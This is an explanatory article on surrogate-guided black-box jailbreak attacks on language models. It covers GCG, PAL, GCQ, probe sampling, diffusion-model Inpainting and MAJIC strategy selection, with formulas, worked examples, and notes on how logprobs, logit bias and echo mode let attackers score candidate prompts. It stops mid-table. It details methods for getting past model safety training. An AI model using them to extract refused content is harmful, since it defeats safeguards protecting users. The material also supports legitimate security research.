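# Surrogate-Guided Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks on Language Models

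## What a surrogate-guided attack is and where the idea came from

A surrogate-guided jailbreak attack is an automated search for a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker cannot inspect the model under attack, the *target model*, and can only send it prompts and read its answers. They therefore run another language model, the *surrogate model* (some papers say "proxy"), on their own hardware, where they can inspect it fully, and use it to choose which prompts to send to the target. They then use the target's answers to decide which of those prompts to keep.

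A *jailbreak* is any prompt that produces such compliance. Users of ChatGPT began writing jailbreaks by hand soon after its release. Jailbreaks can also be generated automatically, but the most direct automated attacks need the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), which the companies that sell access to the largest models usually keep secret. How much protection this secrecy gives depends on what an attacker can achieve with the weights of another model.

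### The attacker's problem

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token's *logprob* is the logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the token is certain and more negative the less likely the token is. An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's weights and can compute every logprob. They can also compute the *gradient*, which estimates how much a small change to each part of the input would change a chosen output. An attacker with *query-only access* sees only what the model's interface returns.

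Interfaces vary a good deal in what they return. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compared commercial services and found that Cohere's returned full logprobs, OpenAI's chat interface returned them only for the five most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned only text. With less information, an attacker has a harder time distinguishing a prompt that almost worked from one that was nowhere near working.

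Queries also take time, incur service charges and carry a risk of exposure, as Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) note in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. The charges add up quickly for language models. The white-box method described next tries up to 256,000 prompts for a single request, and Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that this many queries to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo would cost $18. Those queries would still not give the attacker the model's gradients.

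### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced that method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and surrogate-guided attacks adapt it. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends an *adversarial suffix*, a string of tokens that its search selects, often close to gibberish.

A search needs a number to lower. GCG takes a *goal string*, the text the attacker tries to make the model output, and measures how unlikely the model finds it. Write r for the request, x for the suffix and y for the goal string. The *loss* is then

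L(x) = −log p(y | r followed by x)

and the attack looks for the suffix x that makes L(x) as small as possible. A goal string has several tokens, each with a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probabilities multiply, so the logprobs add. Suppose the goal string has three tokens, with probabilities 0.05, 0.8 and 0.9 under the current suffix. Their product is 0.036 and the loss is about 3.3. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others alone, the product is 0.36 and the loss drops to about 1.0. Here, as often with refusals, nearly all the resistance sits in the opening word.

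Zou and colleagues chose as their goal string an affirmative opening that restates the request, expecting that a model which has begun to agree will carry on. Using a complete answer would have tied the search to one wording when many would do, and to one request when they wanted suffixes that work for many. Using only an agreeable first word was too loose, since a suffix could produce that word by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Because the loss covers only the affirmative opening, it is a proxy for what the attacker wants, and a low loss makes compliance likely but doesn't guarantee it.

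The search changes one token at a time. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of, say, 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single-token changes, far too many to try at every step. GCG therefore splits each step into a *shortlist* and a *selection*.

To make the shortlist, GCG represents each suffix token as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any given token were swapped in at any given position. GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position, about 5,000 swaps in all, and draws 512 of those swaps at random. To make the selection, it runs the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes, computes the exact loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It runs 500 of these steps, which accounts for the 256,000 trials.

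The attack computes the exact loss for each shortlisted swap because the gradient's forecasts are poor. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is not a small change. Suppose the current loss is 4.0 and three candidate swaps have forecast changes of −0.9, −0.7 and −0.4. Their exact losses might be 4.3, 3.1 and 3.6. The swap with the best forecast would raise the loss, but testing all three would show that the second lowers it most.

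AutoPrompt, an earlier method, is almost the same algorithm as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues measured how often each method could make a model output a given harmful string exactly. On Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's more resistant model, the figures were 57% and 3%. Both methods tested the same number of swaps per step, so the gap comes from GCG testing them at many positions instead of one.

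These percentages are *attack success rates* (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds. An ASR means little unless you know what counted as success. AutoPrompt's ASR on Vicuna rose from 25% to 95% when the task was to elicit any reasonable attempt at a harmful instruction, which may need a human reader to judge. Both the task and the success criterion changed, but the size of the increase is still a good reason to be wary of comparing rates across papers.

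Only the shortlist needs white-box access, because computing its gradient requires the model's weights. The selection needs only the loss L(x) for each candidate, which an attacker can get by querying the target if the interface reveals enough about its logprobs. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) bases its attack, GCQ, on this split, and PAL uses the same idea. In both, a surrogate supplies the shortlist and queries to the target determine the selection. Hayase and colleagues also describe the gradient in GCG as a rather weak signal even when it comes from the target itself. If the shortlist is only a coarse filter, a somewhat coarser one from a different model may work nearly as well.

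### Three ways to attack without the weights

An attacker without the target's weights has three broad options, set out here beside the white-box case.

| Attack | Role of a local model | What the target must supply during the search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | None; the attacker holds the target's own weights | Gradients and exact losses | Developers can keep the weights private |
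| Pure transfer | A surrogate hosts the whole search | Nothing; a query comes only once the prompt is finished | The prompt may fail on the target, and the search never finds out |
| Pure query | None | A loss, or some other score, for every candidate | The number of queries |
| Surrogate-guided | A surrogate proposes or filters candidates | A loss or other score for the shortlisted candidates | A surrogate whose ranking is no better than chance |

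In a *pure transfer attack*, the prompt is optimised entirely on the surrogate and must then work on a target that played no part in shaping it. GCG suffixes sometimes transfer this way, succeeding on most test requests for one commercial model and almost none for another. Longer searches do not reliably help. In one run by Zou and colleagues, success against models outside the search rose during the first half of the optimisation and then began to fall, although the loss on the local models did not get worse. By then the suffix was fitting peculiarities of the local models, which a search cannot detect without feedback from the target.

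Pure query attacks score every candidate on the target model itself, so they don't depend on results transferring from another model. But the attacker has to use queries on bad candidates as well as good ones.

A *surrogate-guided attack* can work with a surrogate that resembles the target much less than pure transfer requires. The candidates the surrogate ranks highly only need to include more useful ones than a random draw would, even if its best suffix fails on the target. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate swaps would lower the target's loss. An attacker querying at random finds one per hundred queries on average. If the surrogate's top hundred include 5 of the 10, querying those hundred finds all five, even though the surrogate missed half of the good swaps and was wrong about 95 of the hundred it recommended. These mistakes waste money on queries, but they don't mislead the attacker about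 which suffix works, because the attacker checks each one against the target's own loss.

### The idea in image classification

Researchers first developed both the transfer attack and its combination with queries on image classifiers. In that setting, an *adversarial example* is a picture with slightly altered pixels that a model misclassifies.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, defined transferability as the property that inputs crafted to mislead one model also mislead another, even one of a very different design. To test an attack based on this property, they had Amazon's and Google's commercial services each train a handwritten-digit classifier, which they treated as a black box that returned only labels. Starting from 100 images, they queried the classifier for labels, trained a substitute model on the answers, generated new images where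 the substitute's output was most sensitive, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, adversarial images built on a simple logistic regression substitute fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

Similarity between the substitute and the target already affected how well the attack worked. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, and a neural-network substitute trained with the same 800 queries fooled it only 87% of the time. The difference disappeared with 6,400 queries. In a separate comparison of learning techniques, adversarial images crafted on other kinds of model fooled a decision tree far more often than they fooled a deep network.

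The early transfer rates probably overstate how well the method works. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) shows that image attacks of this kind often rely on knowledge a real outsider would lack, such as the target's training dataset or its number of classes, and that this inflates the measured transfer. The digit experiments partly relied on such knowledge, since their 100 starting images came from the same collection as the classifiers' training data.

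In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that transferred attacks on larger images often caused a wrong answer but rarely a chosen one. They tested five networks against each other using 100 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Images optimised on one network misled another between 61% and 95% of the time, but at most 4% produced the chosen label on a different network. Optimising against four networks at once and testing on the fifth raised that figure to between 11% and 46%. Hayase and colleagues draw a parallel with text, where a transferred suffix can get a model to comply in some way but not to output one exact string.

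Query attacks could make an image classifier output a chosen label almost every time, but they needed many queries. The basic method estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, by raising and lowering the value slightly and measuring the change in the target's score. An ImageNet picture has around 270,000 pixel values, so one full gradient takes about 540,000 queries. Later methods changed all the pixels at once in random directions and averaged the results, which cut the total for a whole attack to thousands or hundreds of queries.

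The step that surrogate-guided language attacks inherit was to stop choosing those directions blindly. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, tilted them towards the gradient of a surrogate. If v is the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length one, each test direction is

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

where w is a random direction at right angles to v. At λ = 1 the attacker simply trusts the surrogate; when λ is close to zero the directions are effectively random. The method sets λ afresh as the attack proceeds, from an estimate of α, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's true one. The attacker can make that estimate with a handful of queries.

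With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average number of queries per successful attack fell from 1,309 to 745 on Inception-v3, from 749 to 331 on VGG-16, and from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50, while the success rate stayed at about 98% or better. The largest proportional drop was on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. Similarity between surrogate and target may therefore help, though three targets are too few to show this. Trusting the surrogate by the wrong amount lost much of the benefit. When λ was fixed at 0.5 on Inception-v3, the average rose to 1,119 queries, which erased most of the saving, and the success rate fell slightly. The surrogate also became less useful as an attack went on.

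On large images, a surrogate gradient can be useful even when it is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Earlier results had suggested otherwise. Liu and colleagues found the gradients of different ImageNet networks almost perpendicular to each other. Suya and colleagues saw the same on two sets of small images and reported no evidence that a local model could help direct the gradient search, but they did not test Cheng and colleagues' method. Cheng and colleagues derive the best λ from the number of dimensions, the number of test directions and α, the cosine between the surrogate gradient and the true one. With 270,000 dimensions and their 50 directions, the formula calls for complete reliance on the surrogate once α passes roughly 0.019. A random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.002 with the true gradient, so even an almost perpendicular surrogate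 gradient can be more useful than 50 random queries. For handwritten digits, with 784 pixels, the threshold is about 0.34, and a cosine near zero can be useless.

Even so, the gains were not always large. A few months before Cheng and colleagues, *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) added surrogate gradients to an attack that uses only the target's final label. With 15,000 queries, the surrogate alone raised success from 33% to 38%, while restricting the search to smooth, low-frequency noise raised it to 57%. Brunner and colleagues valued combining a surrogate with queries because a poor surrogate only slows the attack down, whereas a pure transfer attack would fail.

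Suya and colleagues successfully used the local model in a different way, to generate starting points for a query attack. Adversarial images that had failed to transfer still worked better as starting points than the original images did. On ImageNet, transfer alone succeeded 3.4% of the time, while the hybrid of transfer and queries succeeded nearly 100% of the time. On the two small-image datasets, the hybrid cut the average number of queries against ordinary models by more than 75%.

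### What changes when the input is text

Much of the method for attacking image models depends on changing pixels by tiny amounts. Cheng and colleagues measure how the target's score changes after a tiny step, then combine these measured slopes with the surrogate's gradient to estimate the target's gradient. Tokens can't be changed slightly, so a text attacker can only swap one for another. The attacker therefore uses the surrogate's gradient to rank a finite list of complete replacements, rather than to help estimate the target's gradient, and then scores the replacements one by one with the target.

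Although tokens are discrete, a language model converts each one into a vector of continuous numbers, which an attacker can optimise directly, much as they would optimise pixels. Zou and colleagues found such attacks close to trivial to build. But the resulting vectors usually correspond to no actual tokens, so an attacker can't submit them through a public interface, which accepts only text.

In other respects, jailbreaks give the attacker more freedom. An image attack must keep the picture looking unchanged, and a text attack on a sentiment classifier must preserve the meaning, because otherwise the new answer would not be a mistake. A jailbreak suffix can be any string, however strange, because the model is supposed to refuse the request whatever suffix is added. However, the attacker may need more queries to compute the score. A classifier can return its confidence in every category in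 one reply, but the loss on a goal string is a sum over many tokens, and depending on the interface, each token may need its own queries.

Two language models may also split the same sentence into different tokens, whereas two image classifiers can take the same grid of pixels. Changing one token on the surrogate can therefore change two or three on the target. Zou and colleagues could directly sum gradients from several local models only when those models shared a vocabulary, but the suffixes they found still worked on some models that split text quite differently.

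## How the surrogate proposes and filters candidates

PAL and GCQ both use a surrogate to produce GCG's shortlist of candidates. PAL uses it to supply the starting suffix, find promising token swaps and then screen them. GCQ uses it only for screening, but screens a much larger pool.

### PAL, step by step

Sitawarin and colleagues begin by attacking the surrogate itself. They run GCG++, their improved version of GCG, against it and take the suffix that comes out. In a pure transfer attack, that suffix would go to the target and the work would end there. In PAL it is a first draft, and the attack then repeats these steps:

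1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss and use it to list the 256 most promising replacements for each token of the suffix.
2. Draw 128 single-token swaps at random from those lists.
3. Run the surrogate on all 128 altered suffixes and keep the 32 with the lowest surrogate loss.
4. Query the target with those 32 and work out its loss on each.
5. Continue from the suffix with the lowest target loss.
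6. Optionally, retrain the surrogate on the target's answers, so that the two models behave more alike around the current suffix.

The loop ends when the attacker runs out of queries.

Steps 1 and 2 build a shortlist as GCG does, but with the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. PAL adds step 3, which GCG doesn't need because an attacker who has the target's weights can compute its exact losses directly. In PAL, each target loss requires queries, while surrogate losses take only local computing time, so it makes sense to test every candidate on the surrogate first. The exact surrogate loss also filters out swaps that looked good only because the gradient estimate was inaccurate.

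In an invented example, the current suffix has a target loss of 3.0, and the attacker can query only three of six candidates.

| Candidate | Surrogate loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| B | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| C | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| E | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| F | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The surrogate shortlists A, B and C, so the attacker learns the target's loss only for those three. A ranks first but would raise the target's loss. D would give the lowest loss of the six candidates, but the attacker never tests it. B still lowers the target's loss from 3.0 to 2.7.

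PAL always continues from the best suffix in the new batch, even if it is worse than the one it started from. If B's target loss had been 3.5 instead of 2.7, PAL would have moved to C, although C's loss of 3.3 is worse than the starting loss of 3.0. PAL keeps a separate record of the best suffix so far and returns it at the end. Accepting a worse suffix lets the search leave a dead end, but several poor shortlists in a row can carry it away from its best result.

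PAL's loss differs slightly from GCG's. For each token of the goal string, it measures how far the token's raw score (which the model later converts into a probability) falls below that of the highest-scoring other token. The loss for that token is zero once it scores highest. This suits a target that always outputs its top-scoring token, since raising the goal token's probability further would not change the output.

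RAL, the Random-Search Attack, is PAL without the surrogate, and Sitawarin and colleagues built it partly as a comparison. It skips steps 1 to 3, instead drawing swaps uniformly at random and sending them to the target. RAL costs about 40% as much to run as PAL because it needs no local model, but it succeeded less often.

### GCQ's random changes and its buffer

GCQ, the attack by Hayase and colleagues, searches without gradients by making thousands of copies of the best prompt found so far, each with one randomly chosen token replaced by another. It ranks all the copies by their loss on the surrogate and queries the target with only the top few dozen.

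Replacing GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random proposals reduces success less than one might expect. When Sitawarin and colleagues removed the gradients from GCG++ and changed nothing else, success on Llama-2-7B after 1,000 steps fell from 94% to 78%, still above the 56% of the original GCG with gradients. They had full access to the target's losses, so the test shows only that a good selection step can make up for crude proposals. GCQ compensates by testing many more candidates, since the surrogate can score thousands of them without querying the target.

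GCQ also differs from PAL in what it keeps between steps. PAL keeps only its current suffix, while GCQ keeps a *buffer* of the best prompts that it has scored on the target but not yet used as a starting point. At each step, GCQ takes the best prompt from the buffer, generates and filters changes to it, and queries the target with the shortlist. Each queried prompt replaces the worst one in the buffer if its loss is lower. When all the changes to one prompt turn out badly, the next step can start from another, so a bad shortlist uses up one batch of queries but doesn't move the search to a worse position.

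The buffer also saves queries, because GCQ adds up a prompt's loss token by token and stops once the total exceeds the highest loss in the buffer. This cut the cost of the attack by about 30%.

GCQ doesn't use a surrogate to build its starting prompt. Hayase and colleagues wanted the target to output an exact string, a stricter goal than an affirmative opening, and they began with a prompt that repeats that string as often as it fits. Language models tend to continue repetitions, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo this prompt alone produced 28% of the strings before any search. When they started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. GCQ's results therefore depend heavily on its starting prompt, and comparing it with an attack that starts from a different prompt won't isolate the value of its filter.

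The surrogate and the target may split text into tokens differently, so GCQ converts each candidate to text, which each model then tokenises afresh. Otherwise, the search could arrive at a pair of tokens that the target's tokeniser would never produce from the same letters, and a prompt that works as a list of tokens might then fail as text.

Hayase and colleagues also describe a version without a surrogate. At each step, it tries one replacement at each position of the suffix, then uses the remaining queries on the position where the replacement lowered the target's loss most. This narrows the candidates using the target's own answers, though more crudely than a surrogate would.

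### Ranking better than chance

PAL's filtering step uses only the order of the surrogate's losses, so the shortlist would be the same if every loss were ten times too large. Much of the order can also be wrong, as long as the shortlist holds a larger share of useful candidates than the pool it came from. The algorithm therefore doesn't need the surrogate's loss to approximate the target's closely, although Sitawarin and colleagues write that PAL's success will depend on how closely it does.

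Let s be the share of candidates that would lower the target's loss, and n the number the attacker queries. If the draws are independent, the chance of finding at least one improvement is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 1% of candidates would help and the attacker queries 32 at random, the chance of at least one improvement is 27.5%. If filtering through a surrogate raises the share to 10%, the chance becomes 96.6%, which an attacker without a surrogate would need about 335 queries to match. If the surrogate is misleading and the share on its shortlist falls to 0.1%, the chance drops to about 3%, which is worse than picking at random.

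Improving the surrogate soon adds little to the chance that a batch contains a helpful swap. In a batch of 32, raising the share of helpful swaps from 10% to 20% raises that chance from 96.6% to 99.9%. The attacker still gains something, because the best swap in a batch is likely to be better when more of them help, but most of the benefit comes from the surrogate's first, modest advantage over random selection. The surrogate matters most when helpful swaps are rare. If 30% of all swaps helped, 32 random queries would almost certainly find one.

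The candidate pool limits how much any filter can help. In PAL, step 3 keeps 32 of 128 candidates, so even a perfect surrogate could raise the share of useful ones at most fourfold. If 1% of candidates are useful on average, there is a 28% chance that the 128 include none. PAL therefore depends on the gradient to improve the pool before filtering. A filter can help more in a search like GCQ's, which starts from a larger pool. If 1% of 8,000 random changes are useful, the pool contains 80 useful changes, and a shortlist of 32 needs only about three of them to reach a 10% share.

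The formula is only a rough guide because the candidates on a real shortlist are not independent. They all come from the same prompt, and many may change the same position, so improvements are likely to cluster. For the same average share of improvements, clustering makes a batch more likely to contain several or none.

GCQ's attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used the base version of Mistral 7B as its surrogate, which GCQ's designers considered unsuitable for pure transfer. This model had learned to predict text but had no safety training, so a prompt that works on it may fail on a model trained to refuse. It can still rank thousands of changes by how likely they make the goal string, and GCQ used it to elicit most of the strings. The task may have suited a base model unusually well, because continuing a repeated string is largely ordinary text prediction. But Hayase and colleagues also found that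 a safety-trained surrogate could rank changes usefully even when pure transfer to another safety-trained model failed. With the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna as surrogate for the 7-billion one, pure transfer never produced the exact string, while GCQ did so for 39% of the strings.

### Do the two rankings agree?

One of PAL's measurements seems to count against filtering candidates by the surrogate's loss. Sitawarin and colleagues recorded both models' losses on the suffix chosen at each step, with Llama-2-13B as the target and Vicuna-7B as the surrogate. When the surrogate wasn't retrained, its loss rose or levelled off while the target's fell. If the two losses moved in opposite directions for candidates in general, filtering by the surrogate's loss would be worse than choosing at random, yet PAL consistently beat RAL, which chooses at random.

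Their explanation is that they plotted only the winner of each step, chosen by the target's loss. They suspect that the two losses may still rise and fall together across all the candidates in a step, but they did not test this. PAL's starting point may add to the effect, because GCG++ has already lowered the surrogate's loss before the first query, which leaves that loss more room to rise than to fall.

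When they compared runs with different settings, the target's final loss was lowest where the surrogate's was moderate, and higher where the surrogate's was very low or high. They read the very low surrogate losses as overfitting, with the suffix exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. This is consistent with Zou and colleagues' observation that long searches on local models stopped improving transfer. A surrogate can therefore help choose the next swap even if its loss is a poor indicator of when to stop searching.

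The more direct check is to compare the two rankings within a single step. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) built this check into an attack. They had the target's weights and used a smaller "draft" model to speed up the attack by reducing the computation done on the larger model, but the filtering problem is the same.

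At each step, the draft model scores all 512 of GCG's candidates, and the target scores a small random sample of them, the probe set. The method then compares the order in which the two models rank the k candidates in the probe set. If d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks, the agreement score is

A = 1 − 3 · Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

This is Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings match, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means identical order and 0 means reversed order, so two unrelated rankings score about 0.5. For the six candidates in the table above, the squared differences add up to 20 and the score is 0.71, which is better than chance even though the two models rank different candidates first.

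The agreement score A sets the length of the shortlist. The target evaluates (1 − A) · 512 / R of the draft model's top candidates, where R is a constant that the attacker chooses. With R = 8, the target evaluates about 18 candidates at a score of 0.71 and only 3 at a score of 0.95. The attack then takes the best candidate from the shortlist and the probe set together. Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring agreement once and reusing the score, but the attack ran more slowly. They attribute this to agreement varying with the current suffix, which would mean that a surrogate's usefulness varies with it too. PAL and GCQ query a shortlist of fixed length regardless of agreement.

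With GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that has no safety training, as the draft model for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average step took 2.6 seconds instead of 9.2. The success rate also varied with the draft model. Plain GCG had a success rate of 69%, compared with 85% with GPT-2, 91% with Sheared-LLaMA (a cut-down relative of the target) and 57% with Flan-T5, which has a different design. Cutting the shortlist to an eighth of its usual length with GPT-2 lowered the rate to 60%.

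Bad or excessive filtering would explain the two results below 69%. The two above it need another explanation, because plain GCG already computes the target's exact loss on all 512 candidates, so no filter can find a better swap among them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that filtering adds randomness, which helps a greedy search avoid getting stuck. They also used a lenient test of success, counting any answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase. So the experiment is good evidence that GPT-2 can rank candidates usefully for a much larger, safety-trained model, but weaker evidence that filtering makes attacks more successful.

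### Surrogates that write whole prompts

In PAL and GCQ, the surrogate helps edit a prompt one token at a time. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) introduces an attack called Inpainting, in which the surrogate writes each candidate in full.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, which makes it easy to sample an answer given a prompt, but an attacker wants to sample a prompt given an answer. A *diffusion language model* starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. It can treat a prompt and its answer as one sequence and complete either part from the other. In Inpainting, the attacker fixes the answer to the goal string, and the model fills in a prompt that might have preceded it. Each run yields a complete prompt, usually in natural-looking language, without gradients or search.

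The chance of success follows the same formula as before, where s is now the *overlap*, the probability that a single prompt sampled from the surrogate works on the target, and n is the number of samples. With an overlap of 0.1%, the chance that at least one prompt works is 9.5% for 100 samples and 86% for 2,000. The samples are independent because each prompt comes from a separate run, whereas independence was doubtful for a shortlist of token swaps.

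The harder part of the argument is explaining why the overlap should be large enough to matter. This explanation relies on a common reference, which one can think of as the distribution of text both models learned from. The surrogate's prompts for the goal string may differ from the reference by ε₁, and the target's answers to any prompt may differ from it by ε₂. Both are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

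Suppose answers receive a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and a prompt works if its average score is at least τ. Since the target's answers are within ε₂ of the reference, its average score on any prompt is too. A prompt that averages τ + ε₂ under the reference must therefore average at least τ on the target. Let Q be the share of the reference's prompts for the goal string that clear this higher mark. The surrogate's share can be smaller by at most ε₁, so

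s ≥ Q − ε₁

If Q is 6% and ε₁ is 5%, the overlap is at least 1%, and 100 samples have at least a 63% chance of including a working prompt. If ε₁ is 6% or more, the inequality gives no guarantee. Keeping ε₁ below Q is demanding because small differences at each token can add up over a whole prompt. The paper does not measure either gap directly.

Safety training creates a second difficulty because it is meant to make the target's answers differ from ordinary text on exactly these prompts. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the bound needs the gaps to be small only on the prompts that still work. The safety-trained target itself can also serve as the reference, which makes ε₂ zero. But then similar training data is no longer a reason to expect a large overlap, so one has to measure it.

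The measurements suggest that a useful overlap can survive safety training. With 2,000 prompts per request, Inpainting succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests against three versions of Llama 3 8B that their developers had hardened against attack. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, with 100 prompts per request, it succeeded on 53%, compared with 4% for transferred GCG suffixes. An automated judge decided what counted as harmful, and over 2,000 tries even a rare error could register as a success. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of the result, because Best-of-N, which randomly scrambles the characters of a request, also had 2,000 tries and reached only 2% on the most resistant model, where Inpainting reached 88%.

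As with GCQ, the surrogate that worked was a base model. Diffusion models further trained as question-answering assistants did poorly, apparently because learning to produce answers from prompts had damaged their ability to produce prompts from answers. Among the three base models tested, those trained on more text did better against the hardened targets, as expected from the overlap argument, but the models also differed in other ways.

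Inpainting is close to pure transfer, because the target is not used to write the prompts, only to test them afterwards. The paper also tested a guided version, which generated several candidates in each round of filling in and kept the one that made the target most likely to produce the goal string. This did no better than using the same number of queries on extra unguided prompts. Feedback from the target may help less when the surrogate's proposals are already good.

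Another way to use that feedback is to change the generator itself. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, score a diffusion model's prompts by the target's answers, pair better prompts with worse ones, and train the model to favour the better prompt in each pair. They then sample from the improved model and repeat. This needs no gradients from the target, and later rounds succeed on requests where the earlier generator failed.

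### Surrogates that suggest a strategy

Many jailbreaks are readable rewordings of a request, and the attacker has to choose an approach, such as a fictional setting or an assigned role. *MAJIC* (Qi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to decide which approach to try first and which to try after a failure. It runs the surrogate on 50 practice requests before contacting the target.

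A separate language model rewrites each practice request using every strategy in turn. When a strategy fails on the surrogate, the same model applies a second one to the failed prompt. The results form a table of how often each strategy j succeeds after each strategy i has failed. A softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities and favours the larger ones, converts each row into probabilities for choosing the next strategy. For example, if three strategies succeed 60%, 40% and 20% of the time after a given failure, the attack would choose them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at one setting of the softmax. Because all three can be chosen, the attack can still try the strategy that the target is weakest against, even if the surrogate ranked it too low.

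These odds are a *prior*, a starting estimate that later evidence can correct. After each attempt on the target, a judge model decides whether it succeeded, and the attack adjusts the entry for the pair of strategies it just used. The adjustment depends on the result and on how promising the next moves look. Adjustments get smaller as the attack goes on, and from time to time the attack shifts the whole table slightly towards equal odds so that it keeps trying neglected strategies.

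This job requires a different kind of surrogate from GCQ's. An unaligned base model would be useless here because it has no trained refusals to test rewordings against. Qi and colleagues chose their surrogate partly for its strong safety behaviour. They use only its answers, not its gradients or losses, and the target needs to return only text.

It is hard to tell how much the surrogate's prior contributes, because the variants that drop it also drop the updates from the target. Against GPT-4o, the full method succeeded on 95.7% of requests with an average of 13 queries. Applying the same strategies in a fixed order succeeded on 68.5%, and choosing them at random succeeded on 65.2%, both with more than 30 queries. Qi and colleagues do not report a test of the full method that starts from equal odds and keeps the updates, which would separate the two effects. With a budget of one query, the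 full method succeeded on about 12% of requests, so the prior alone did not often find a winning strategy on the first try.

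## What the target's answers must reveal

PAL and GCQ query the target with a few dozen candidates at a time, and nearly all of them fail. To improve from one step to the next, the attacker has to know which failure came closest to success. This requires a *graded* signal, a number that changes when a candidate gets slightly better. Whether an attacker can get one, and how easily, depends on the target's interface.

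Suppose the first token of the goal string has a probability of 0.0001 under the starting suffix, and each good swap multiplies it by 1.5. Reaching a probability of 0.5 then takes about 21 good swaps. An attacker who can see the token's logprob can recognize each good swap because the loss falls by about 0.4, but one who sees only text gets refusals until the last few swaps and can't tell the good swaps from the bad ones. Asking the same question many times doesn't help much, since an opening this unlikely turns up about once in 10,000 answers.

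Inpainting and MAJIC need only a success or failure result for each attempt, because a complete prompt has a realistic chance of working. A single-token swap rarely turns a refusal into compliance by itself, so an attack built from such swaps must measure partial progress.

### The price of a score

In early 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues checked nine commercial interfaces for logprobs, *logit bias* and *echo mode*. Logit bias lets a developer raise or lower the model's raw score for chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. Echo mode returns logprobs for the user's text as well as for the model's answer. Two of the nine interfaces had all three features, and four had none.

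Echo mode is the most convenient for an attacker, who can send the request, suffix and goal string together and get the whole loss from one query. Without it, the attacker must score the goal string one token at a time. The model's own answer soon departs from the goal string, so each query must include the goal tokens up to that point and ask for the next one.

The table shows how this affects a search with PAL's batch size of 32 candidates, an 18-token goal string (about the average in PAL's tests) and a budget of 25,000 queries.

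| What the interface offers | Queries per candidate | Queries per step | Steps within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs with echo mode | 1 | 32 | 781 |
| Full logprobs, no echo mode | 18 | 576 | 43 |
| Top five logprobs and logit bias | up to 36 | up to 1,152 | 21 |

OpenAI's chat interface was in the last group. Its list of the five most likely tokens usually left out the goal token, because a model that is about to refuse gives an agreeable opening a low probability. PAL and GCQ recovered the missing probability by adding a bias large enough to lift the goal token into the list. Since the attacker knows the size of the bias, they can calculate what the probability would have been without it. PAL needed two queries for each hidden token, one with the bias and one without.

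A narrow interface also makes the surrogate more valuable. Each bad candidate it removes saves one query with echo mode, but up to 36 if the interface returns only the top five logprobs.

### Ranking by the longest matching prefix

Twenty-one steps are too few for this search, so PAL stops scoring most candidates early. It queries the target for the first goal token under every candidate, then checks the second token only for candidates where the target output the first, and so on. PAL keeps the candidates that match the longest prefix of the goal string and chooses among them by their loss. If all 32 fail at the first token, the step takes at most 64 queries instead of 1,152.

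This makes sense for a target that always outputs its most likely token. If the answer opens with a refusal, it doesn't matter how likely the rest of the goal string would have been after a different opening. But the best candidate for the search to build on may be one that narrowly missed the first token. In this invented example, the goal string has four tokens, and the table gives the probability of each.

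| Candidate | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Loss on the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 4.0 |
| G | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

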